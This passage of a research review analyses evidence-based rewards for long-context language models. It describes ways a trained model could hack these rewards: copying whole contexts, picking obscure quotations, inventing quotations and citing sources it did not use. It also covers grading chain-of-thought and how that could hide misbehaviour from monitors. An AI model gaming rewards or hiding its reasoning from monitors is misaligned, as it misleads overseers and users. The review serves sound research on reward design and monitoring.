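Listing every passage therefore earns little, but a list that includes all the marked passages can score higher than one with a single omission and a single mistake, even if more than half of its entries are wrong. Adding a doubtful passage raises the expected score if its chance of being marked is greater than a fifth of the current F-score. At an F-score of 0.75, any passage with more than a 15% chance is worth adding. If precision and recall counted equally, the threshold would be 37.5%.

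A model that can't tell which passages matter does best by listing all of them, because each has an 8% chance of being marked and the threshold never rises above about 6%. Listing them all would earn a reward of only 0.30, so the model still has a strong incentive to learn to choose.

Chen and colleagues say that values of β above 2 make the model select too much irrelevant text, while lower values make it too cautious. Their training curves show recall, which also rises when a model lists more passages. Plotting precision as well would show how much of the improvement came from better selection.

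RARE might offer a much easier shortcut, depending on how its judge grades evidence. Lee and colleagues describe no penalty for copying too much, and they did not publish the prompt for judging evidence. If that prompt resembles their prompt for grading answers, the judge would accept a complete hint surrounded by irrelevant paragraphs but reject a short extract that left out part of the hint. A model would then earn the reward more reliably by copying the whole context than by selecting from it.

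The token limits would not prevent a model from copying its entire prompt. Training prompts contain at most 4,096 tokens and responses can contain 8,192, so the model would still have at least half of its response left.

The span in RARE's one published output is short, which suggests that the model did not always copy everything. But the model wrote that span from its own work, which is another shortcut. Lee and colleagues could test for the first shortcut by comparing the length of the spans with that of the hints, and for the second by removing the hint from the context and measuring how often the model still matches it.

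### When LongR discourages a necessary quotation

Because LongR averages its quotation scores, adding a necessary quotation with a low score can reduce the reward. Suppose a question requires two quotations. One contains an unusual name and scores 0.91, and the other uses everyday words and scores 0.60. Quoting only the first earns 0.91, while quoting both earns about 0.76.

A right answer is worth 2 points, so the second quotation raises the expected reward only if it improves the chance of a right answer by at least about 8 percentage points, which it sometimes will. But if all sixteen rollouts in a group answer correctly, eight with one quotation and eight with both, the incomplete responses get an advantage of +1 and the complete ones get −1, unless a filter removes the group because all its answers are right.

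Averaging also leaves an incentive for long quotations. The verifier may predict the first few tokens of a quotation poorly because it isn't yet clear which part of the document is being quoted. Suppose that the first five tokens each have a conditional loss of 3 and later ones have a loss of 0.05, while every token would have a loss of 4 without the document. A quotation of 10 tokens then scores 0.62, and one of 100 tokens scores 0.95. Longer text is usually easier to predict even without the document, but the long quotation would still score 0.90 if its loss without the document were halved.

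### LongR's failed reward

Before settling on the proportional reward, Yu and colleagues tried rewarding the absolute fall in the verifier's loss. They report that the model tended to hack this reward by producing unnecessarily long or obscure quotations, which are hard to predict without the document.

The proportional reward still favors obscure text, but much less than the absolute reward does. Suppose an obscure quotation has a loss of 5.0 without the document and 0.45 with it, while a plainer one has losses of 2.5 and 0.40. Their absolute rewards are 4.55 and 2.10. If the other rewards stayed the same, a wrong answer with the obscure quotation would earn 5.55 in total, compared with 5.10 for a right answer with the plainer one. The proportional rewards for the two quotations are 0.91 and 0.84, so the right answer would earn a much higher total.

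The effect on performance was less clear. The table gives overall scores on LongBench v2.

| Model | Outcome reward alone | With absolute reward | With proportional reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 32.80 | 32.41 | 36.23 |
| Qwen3-4B | 30.42 | 31.61 | 35.44 |

The 8B model's 0.4-point drop is well within the variation that Yu and colleagues found when they resampled answers from one trained model. Its score fell by 7.4 points on the longest documents but rose by 4.8 on medium-length ones. The 4B model did slightly better with the absolute reward than without it. A model can therefore score higher on a benchmark when trained with a reward that its own designers consider hackable, so a higher score alone can't show that the model's evidence has improved.

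Yu and colleagues don't give the average length or rarity of the quotations under each reward. Those figures would show how widespread the hacking was and whether the proportional reward stopped it.

### What LongR's own tests cover

Yu and colleagues tested their final reward more thoroughly than RARE, LongRLVR or EAPO tested theirs. Some tests compare how trained models behave on needle-in-a-haystack tasks. Others use the verifier to score sentences the researchers prepared.

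| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| Length of responses | About the same for LongR and outcome training, from 8,000 to 128,000 tokens of context |
| Number of quotations other than the planted sentence | Nearly the same for LongR and outcome training |
| Position of the evidence in the document | Mean reward of 0.86 near the start, 0.86 in the middle and 0.85 near the end |
| Switching the question between two facts with random identifiers | The requested fact always scored higher, including after the facts swapped places |
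| Irrelevant sentences with rare names, numerical records or facts specific to the document | The evidence always scored higher, by an average of 0.25, 0.32 and 0.40 |

The length and quotation counts suggest that LongR did not teach the model to copy text indiscriminately. But the number of irrelevant quotations hardly changed, and it should have fallen if the reward had taught the model to select evidence better. These tasks may be too simple to show an improvement, because the model only has to find one sentence planted in unrelated text.

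The switching test addresses the serious objection that the reward might depend only on how rare a quotation is. Both sentences contained random identifiers and both were in the document, yet the higher score switched from one to the other when the question changed.

An irrelevant quotation still earns a positive reward, as Yu and colleagues acknowledge in an appendix, although they write in the main text that the reward for irrelevant content falls to nearly zero. If the evidence scored about 0.86 in the test with irrelevant sentences, as it did in the position test, the irrelevant sentences earned roughly 0.46 to 0.61. A response with no quotations earns 0, so a model that can't find the evidence does better by quoting something irrelevant than by quoting nothing.

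The prepared sentences also make relevance unusually easy to detect, because the question directly asks for one of the facts. In the Dell example, the question doesn't mention Texas. If the documents named the highest city in Texas and the highest city in Tennessee, both sentences would resemble the question equally, and the verifier would have to work out the state first to favor the right one. The tests don't show whether a 4-billion-parameter verifier can do this when it scores a quotation.

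The prepared sentences measure whether the verifier ranks ordinary evidence above ordinary distractors. They don't show what happens after the model has trained against the reward, because a model in training can discover kinds of quotation that the researchers didn't anticipate. A stronger test would use questions that require several facts, take quotations from successive checkpoints, and have people judge their relevance. If the reward kept rising while the human ratings stayed flat, the model would be exploiting the reward formula.

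### When a judge makes mistakes

A judge model can also reward poor evidence, and the effect depends on whether its mistakes are random. If a judge accepts 90% of good extracts and 10% of bad ones, good extracts earn 0.8 more on average, so training still moves in the right direction. Even a judge that reversed 40% of otherwise correct decisions would favor good extracts by 0.2. In *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit*, Lv, Xie and colleagues (2025) randomly reversed 40% of the rewards for mathematics answers, and Qwen2.5-7B still reached 72% accuracy, compared with 75% with accurate rewards.

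Systematic mistakes are more dangerous than random ones. If the same judge accepts 95% of extracts that copy the whole context, copying earns more than careful selection. The judge could be 90% accurate on rollouts from the untrained model, which rarely copies everything, and still reward copying once the model starts doing it.

EAPO's judge never sees the document, so it can't tell whether a quotation is genuine. An invented sentence that neatly answers the question might look more specific and complete than a real passage.

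The human check that Guan and colleagues conducted could also miss invented quotations, because an invented quotation could be enough to support the answer. The EAPO model's perfect result on a needle-in-a-haystack test shows that it can find real text, although the untrained and outcome-trained models missed only a few cases. A program could catch invented quotations with little computation by searching the document for each one. It would first need to split quotations where the model had joined separate fragments with an ellipsis.

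The judge's measured accuracy rose during retraining, but the test didn't penalize extra quotations, so the judge could have improved partly by learning to prefer longer sets. Comparing it with a rule that always picks the longest set would show how much this matters.

### Does retraining correct the judge?

Guan and colleagues retrain the judge only on its scores that agreed with the outcome. Whether this corrects the judge's mistakes depends on how much getting the right answer depends on the evidence. Suppose half of the rollouts have good evidence, the judge scores both good and poor evidence correctly 70% of the time, and good evidence leads to a right answer 80% of the time. The table compares a case where poor evidence usually leads to a wrong answer with one where the model can answer equally well from memory.

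| | Answers depend on the evidence | Answers come from memory |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers after poor evidence | 30% | 80% |
| Correct scores before filtering | 70% | 70% |
| Correct scores after filtering | 87.5% | 70% |
| Poor evidence with a high score, before filtering | 30% | 30% |
| Poor evidence with a high score, after filtering | 16% | 63% |

In the first case, the filter removes most mistakes, and retraining should improve the judge. In the second, the filter removes correct scores and mistakes at the same rate. It also discards most of the low scores for poor evidence, because the answers were right anyway. Most of the remaining examples of poor evidence therefore have high scores, and the retrained judge could become more lenient towards poor evidence.

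The filter can't correct a mistake that the judge always makes. If the judge always gives invented quotations a high score, the filter keeps those that precede right answers and discards the rest. Every invented quotation in the new training data then has a high score, which reinforces the judge's mistake. Fixing this would require scores from another source, such as people or a judge that can read the document.

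The rise from 69% to 74% suggests that retraining corrected more mistakes than it confirmed on the test questions. Those tests didn't separate out the questions the model could answer from memory, where the filter is least reliable.

Guan and colleagues use the same judge prompt to grade final answers for the outcome reward and for the final evaluation, so a model that learned to exploit leniency in that prompt would also score higher in the evaluation. This could inflate the gains of both EAPO and the outcome-trained model over no training. It wouldn't obviously favor EAPO, because the outcome-trained model had at least as much incentive to exploit the prompt. The problem matters less for LongBench v2, whose questions are multiple-choice.

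### Gains with a different cause

A benchmark score can rise even when the reward is unrelated to the quality of the response. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B random rewards during reinforcement learning. Its accuracy on the MATH-500 mathematics benchmark rose by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points with correct rewards. Llama and OLMo models gained little or nothing from such rewards. Lv and colleagues rewarded Qwen2.5-7B for phrases typical of careful reasoning, without checking its answers, and it reached over 70% accuracy.

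Random rewards can't teach a model which responses are better, because they don't depend on the responses. Shao and colleagues attribute the effect of random rewards to GRPO's cap on the size of each update, which can reinforce habits the model already has. Some of the Qwen model's habits, such as writing code while it reasons about mathematics, happen to be useful.

Lee and colleagues cite this work as evidence of a weakness in outcome rewards, but it is just as relevant to evidence rewards. Guan and colleagues and Yu and colleagues trained only Qwen models. Both groups also compare their methods with outcome training, which should produce many of the same side effects. But this comparison doesn't fully control for those effects, because an evidence reward also updates the model on questions where every answer earns the same outcome reward. If almost any update strengthens a useful habit,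 the extra updates could help even when the evidence scores are meaningless.

Results from other model families make this explanation less likely for some designs. LongRLVR also produced large gains on RULER's question-answering tasks with LLaMA-3.1-8B. RARE's gains, averaged over datasets and distractors, were at least as large for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B as for the Qwen models. In addition, the studies of random rewards used mathematics problems, so the effects they found may not extend to questions about long documents.

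A model may also improve by learning the required answer format, but this probably explains little of the gain in LongR's LongBench v2 results. Yu and colleagues gave 0.25 points for any answer that the scoring program couldn't read, which is what a random guess among four options would earn on average. A model that was still guessing would therefore gain nothing on average by learning to write readable answers. Before reinforcement learning, the 8B model scored only 26.6, close to the 25 expected from guessing.

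Additional training runs could separate the remaining explanations. Each would keep the outcome reward and change only the evidence reward.

| Evidence reward in the control | If the control matches the full method |
|---|---|
| None, but with the same instructions to quote | Writing out evidence is enough |
| Real evidence scores, shuffled among the rollouts for each question | The extra updates are enough |
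| A fixed reward for any exact quotation | Accurate copying is enough, whether or not the text is relevant |

The control that Yu and colleagues trained with the quotation prompt is of the first type, and it did not match LongR. There doesn't seem to be a published run of the second type for RARE, LongRLVR, EAPO or LongR. This test would be particularly useful because shuffling preserves the size and spread of the evidence scores while removing their connection to the evidence. It would also be easy to set up, since it needs no new data or judge. Repeating it on a Qwen model and a Llama model would show whether extra updates help only the Qwen family.

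## Whether the quoted evidence produces the answer

A model may learn to quote exactly the right passage and still take its answer from somewhere else. A reader who sees a quotation next to an answer is likely to assume that the quotation is relevant to the question, that it supports the answer, and that the model used it. These are separate claims, and the evidence rewards described so far check only relevance and, in some designs, support.

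A reader can judge relevance and support from the text. In the Dell example, the sentence about Texas is relevant whatever answer follows it. For a reader who knows the towns of Texas, it supports Fort Davis but not Austin. Whether the model used the sentence depends on how it produced its answer. It used the sentence if a different sentence would have led it to a different answer, and a reader can't tell that from the response alone.

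### Two models that write the same response

Two models could both quote the sentence about Texas, reason from Dell to Texas to Fort Davis, and answer correctly. The first learned from the sentence which state the question was about. The second had learned in earlier training that Dell is a Texas company, so it would have answered Fort Davis without the sentence. It quotes the sentence only because training rewarded such quotations.

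Both responses earn an outcome reward of 1 and an evidence reward of 1. LongRLVR would also give each the full 2 points, for a perfect list of passages and a right answer. A better judge model wouldn't help, because the two texts are identical and a reward calculated from the text alone must be the same for both.

Further training won't necessarily make the second model answer from the documents, either. Once every rollout quotes the right sentence, they all get the same evidence reward, which cancels out when GRPO subtracts the group's mean reward. The outcome reward then favors whichever method gives more right answers, which would be memory if answering from memory is right 90% of the time and answering from the documents is right 80% of the time.

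This is a problem for Lee and colleagues' explanation of RARE. They write that RARE rewards a model that "identifies and uses the correct source during reasoning". But a match with the gold reference shows only that the model identified the source. RARE can withhold the evidence reward from a lucky guess that quotes the office lease, but not from one that quotes the sentence about Texas. The fall in distracted reasoning during RARE training doesn't show that the model uses the source either, because a model that ignores the documents and answers from memory isn't distracted.

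The claim is more plausible for questions that the model can't answer from memory. If the answer depends on a figure that appears only in the document, a right answer is good evidence that the model read the document. The outcome reward already encourages reading in such cases, and an evidence reward can help the model find the useful passage more often. But a language model can probably answer many of the questions in RARE's training set from memory, since it already knows much of what their hints contain.

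### Experiments that change the evidence

Researchers can test for use by changing the evidence and checking whether the answer changes. In the Dell example, they could delete the sentence about Texas from the documents. They could also edit it to say Colorado, where the highest city is Leadville. Or they could leave the documents alone, stop the model just after it writes its quotation, change Texas to Colorado there, and let the model continue. The expected answers depend on what the model relies on:

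| What the answer depends on | Sentence deleted from the documents | Documents changed to Colorado | Only the quotation changed to Colorado |
|---|---|---|---|
| The quotation | Probably not Fort Davis | Leadville | Leadville |
| The documents, read directly | Probably not Fort Davis | Leadville | Fort Davis |
| Memory | Fort Davis | Fort Davis | Fort Davis |

Deleting the quoted sentence is the simplest of these tests, but its results are hard to interpret. The answer may stay the same because another passage contains the same fact, or because the model had already learned the fact in training. In either case, the sentence may still have contributed to the original answer.

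Replacing the fact avoids this problem because the model's memory and the documents then support different answers. However, this only shows which source prevails when the two conflict, and the model may rely on them differently when they agree. It is also sensible for a model to reject a false sentence when it has the correct fact in memory. The edit works best if the document gives a reason to accept it, for example if it is recent and reports that Dell has moved.

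The *MisleadQA* experiments were similar to this test. When the context contained a false answer, models usually gave it instead of the answer they knew, so even models without an evidence reward often follow a short text over their own memory. This may not hold for long documents and written reasoning.

Changing only the quotation shows whether the model answers from it or goes back to the documents. This matters to anyone who treats the quotation as an explanation of the answer. But a model might notice that its quotation no longer matches the document and correct itself, so an unchanged answer could be a sign of careful reading.

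All these tests need a control, because small edits can change a long response for reasons unrelated to the evidence. Suppose a model gives 200 right answers with perfect quotations. Changing the quoted fact in the documents alters 120 of the answers, and changing an irrelevant sentence alters 10. The effect of the quoted fact is then 60% minus 5%, or 55 percentage points.

Researchers could test the claim about RARE by comparing this figure for the RARE model and the outcome-trained model on questions that both answer correctly. The comparison is possible even if the outcome-trained model writes no quotations, because the test edits the documents. If RARE makes models rely more on the documents, the RARE model's figure should be higher. If the two figures were equal, RARE might still improve accuracy, but not by making answers depend more on the documents.

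### What tests of citations have found

Research on citations makes the same distinction between support and use. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) calls a citation faithful only if the answer causally depends on the cited document. In one of its examples, a model answers from what it learned in training and cites a document that happens to agree. The citation is correct but unfaithful, and the paper calls this post-rationalization.

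In *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, Khan and Bhuyan (2026) adapted a test by Wallat and colleagues to find out whether reinforcement learning makes citations more faithful. They gave a model a question and five passages, and told it to end each sentence of its answer with one citation. They then copied four words from one of those sentences to the end of a passage that the model hadn't cited for that sentence, and ran the model again.

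In one case, the model correctly answered that Heath Ledger played the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited an article about him. Khan and Bhuyan added the words "Heath Ledger plays the" to a plot summary of a Batman cartoon. The model gave the same answer but cited the plot summary, although the article was still available.

They ran this test on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and on three search agents that other groups had trained from it with reinforcement learning. The table shows the percentage of cited sentences whose citation moved to the altered passage.

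| Questions | Original model | Search-R1 | ReSearch | R-Search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 14.0 | 12.8 | 14.1 | 14.7 |
| QAMPARI | 9.1 | 13.4 | 7.5 | 12.2 |
| HAGRID | 14.8 | 13.8 | 13.6 | 18.6 |
| RAGTruth | 2.9 | 4.1 | 3.6 | 5.9 |

None of the agents clearly improved on the original model. R-Search did worse on all four datasets, but only the 3-point difference on RAGTruth is statistically significant. Khan and Bhuyan report that the original model's rate on the three Wikipedia-based datasets is roughly one citation in seven, but their counts (145 of 1,123) are closer to one in eight.

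The experiment could reliably detect only changes of about seven points or more, which is half of the original rate on Natural Questions and HAGRID. Reinforcement learning could therefore have reduced the rate by a third without the experiment detecting it. The agents also had to work in an unfamiliar format, with fixed passages and no searching. Between 15% and 52% of responses were refusals, depending on the model and dataset.

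Such tests can easily mislead without control runs. In one version, Khan and Bhuyan planted the four words in a passage that the model already cited for a different sentence. The new answers cited that passage somewhere in 79% to 90% of cases. Without the planted words, the figure was 100%, because they had chosen only passages that the answer already cited. The 79% to 90% is therefore not evidence of frequent post-rationalization.

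Even with good controls, this test measures how easily a citation moves, but the answer may depend on neither passage. A model that answers from memory but always cites the best article would pass. Moving the citation may also be partly defensible, since the altered passage contains some of the words in the answer. Khan and Bhuyan acknowledge this but did not check by hand how often it happens.

The experiment also doesn't show what an evidence reward would do. Search-R1 and ReSearch were rewarded for their final answers. R-Search was rewarded for steps in its search as well as its final answer, so it is the closest of the three to an evidence-trained model, but no part of its reward checked whether a citation pointed to the passage the sentence was based on. Khan and Bhuyan also cite Xu and colleagues (2025), who found that the reasoning of Search-R1 and ReSearch doesn't always match their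 searches, the information they retrieve or their answers. No one seems to have published a test of this kind on models trained with RARE, LongRLVR, EAPO or LongR.

### Rewards that come closer to use

LEAR comes closer than these designs because part of its reward depends on an answer that the model writes from only the question and its extract. This directly tests whether the extract supports the answer, but it doesn't test whether the model used the extract for its full-context answer, which it writes while seeing all the passages. Zhao and colleagues keep the full-context answer in the reward because it helps training converge. As with the office lease, a model that remembers the answer can also earn the reward with a useless extract.

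The designers could leave out questions that the model can answer without any passages. A right answer would then have to come from the extract, though the model could still find the answer in the passages and write it into the extract. This would be better than subtracting the score that the model would get from the question alone, much as the consistency reward of Ramnath and colleagues does, because GRPO cancels out that score if the designers calculate it once per question.

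LEAR offers a stronger guarantee when a second model answers from the extract, as it did in most of Zhao and colleagues' tests. That model doesn't receive the original passages, so its answer can't depend on passage text that the extract leaves out, though it can still answer from memory. Other designs could do the same by deleting everything except the question and the quotations before the final answer, but an incomplete quotation would then harm the answer more.

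Khan and Bhuyan propose using their test as a training penalty. A program would plant words from a rollout's answer in an uncited passage, run the model again, and lower the reward if the citation moved. This needs no judge model, but it requires extra generation. A model that answers from memory could also avoid the penalty by learning to cite more consistently.

A more direct method would be to train on altered copies of the questions, with the key fact and the expected answer both changed. A model that answers Fort Davis from memory would be right on the original Dell question but wrong on the Colorado copy. An ordinary outcome reward on the copy would therefore favor rollouts that take the state from the document. However, the model could learn to accept whatever its documents say, including the kind of false statement that *MisleadQA* tested. Using invented companies would avoid training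 it to accept falsehoods about real ones, but the model would have no remembered answers about them, so the training might not change how it behaves when it does remember an answer.

### The dispute over grading reasoning

Some evidence rewards are based on part of a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before its answer. Researchers disagree about whether training should reward this reasoning at all. Lee and colleagues conclude from their results that training should reward the reasoning process as well as the outcome. On this view, rewarding only the outcome leaves too much of the reasoning unguided, and rewarding good evidence makes the reasoning better grounded and easier to check.

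Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, provide some support for rewarding reasoning, although their reward concerns the model's own output and not its sources. They add a training stage that rewards reasoning for being informative about that output, as measured by mutual information:

mutual information = uncertainty about the output − uncertainty about the output after reading the reasoning

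If a model answers Fort Davis half of the time and Austin the other half, someone who knows this but sees only the question has one bit of uncertainty about which answer the model will give. If the model's reasoning always reveals which answer is coming, someone who also reads the reasoning has no uncertainty left.

Bakker and Anwar tested the method on three models whose reasoning had become harder to monitor after earlier training, and monitoring improved in all three. In models without this problem, the method made unsafe responses easier to predict and the reasoning more relevant to the final answer. But high mutual information between the reasoning and the answer doesn't alone show that the model used the reasoning to reach the answer. Reasoning that only states an answer the model would have given anyway is just as informative, so a researcher would still need to change the reasoning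 and check whether the answer changes.

Opponents of grading worry that it teaches models to write what graders like. According to the position paper *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), a model's reasoning may contain information that training discourages the model from showing in its outputs, such as an intent to misbehave. If graders also score the reasoning, training puts the same pressure on it. The model could then learn to leave out statements that graders penalize without changing what it does.

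OpenAI sides with the opponents in its own training policy. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* gave initial guidelines for reinforcement learning on its most advanced models. One guideline, The Indian Express reported in *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, is that automated graders should not be able to see a model's step-by-step reasoning. By November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) listed, among the processes the company had introduced, safety cases, which are structured arguments that a training run is safe enough to continue.

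OpenAI has not always kept graders away from the reasoning. In a post about several models whose reasoning graders had scored by accident, OpenAI reported no clear loss of monitorability, meaning how well an observer can detect or predict a model's behavior. Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"* mostly agreed with the analysis. OpenAI couldn't rule out effects that are harder to measure, though. It still expects enough pressure of this kind to reduce monitorability, and still aims to avoid it. OpenAI researchers also expect models to become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they grow more capable, according to Pachocki and colleagues (2026), in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*

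These results conflict less than the two positions do. Bakker and Anwar's reward uses no monitor and no labels for good or bad reasoning, so it gives the model no direct incentive to please a particular grader. The accidental grading at OpenAI did involve graders, but it apparently didn't apply enough pressure to cause measurable harm. Neither result shows what would happen if a judge with definite preferences scored a model's reasoning throughout a long training run.

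### Grading only the evidence

An evidence reward doesn't have to involve the whole chain of thought. LongRLVR's program needs only a list of passage numbers, and the judges in RARE and EAPO need only the quoted or paraphrased evidence. Among designs that use more of the reasoning, LEAR rewards the rationale for leading to a right answer and for its length, while RSRR and LongPAS score the reasoning itself.

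A developer who wanted to keep reasoning away from graders could therefore use a separate evidence span, which the model would ideally write in the final response, after its private reasoning. If the span were inside the reasoning, as LongR's quotations are, a program would have to extract it before a grader saw anything. But moving the quotation to the end also makes it easier for the model to choose evidence after settling on an answer, which citation researchers call post-rationalization. One compromise would be to have the model write the evidence in one stage and the answer in the next, and to show graders only those two outputs.

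A judge that never sees the reasoning can't directly reward it for sounding convincing. Some indirect pressure remains, because plain GRPO also reinforces the reasoning that led to a well-scored quotation, but an outcome reward has the same effect. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain of thought monitorability* found that reinforcement learning at current frontier scales doesn't appear to meaningfully reduce monitorability. Designers could reduce the pressure by applying the evidence part of the advantage only to the quoted tokens, though some could remain because the model uses the same parameters to write its reasoning.

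Grading a separate span thus avoids most of the conflict, but it doesn't directly reward the rest of the reasoning for being well grounded, as supporters of process rewards want. The span also becomes an output that the model has learned to write for a grader. A reader can check whether it is relevant and supports the answer, but can't treat it as a record of how the model reached that answer. Altering the documents could encourage the model to use the evidence without this problem, because a program only has to compare the model's new answer with the one the changed fact requires.
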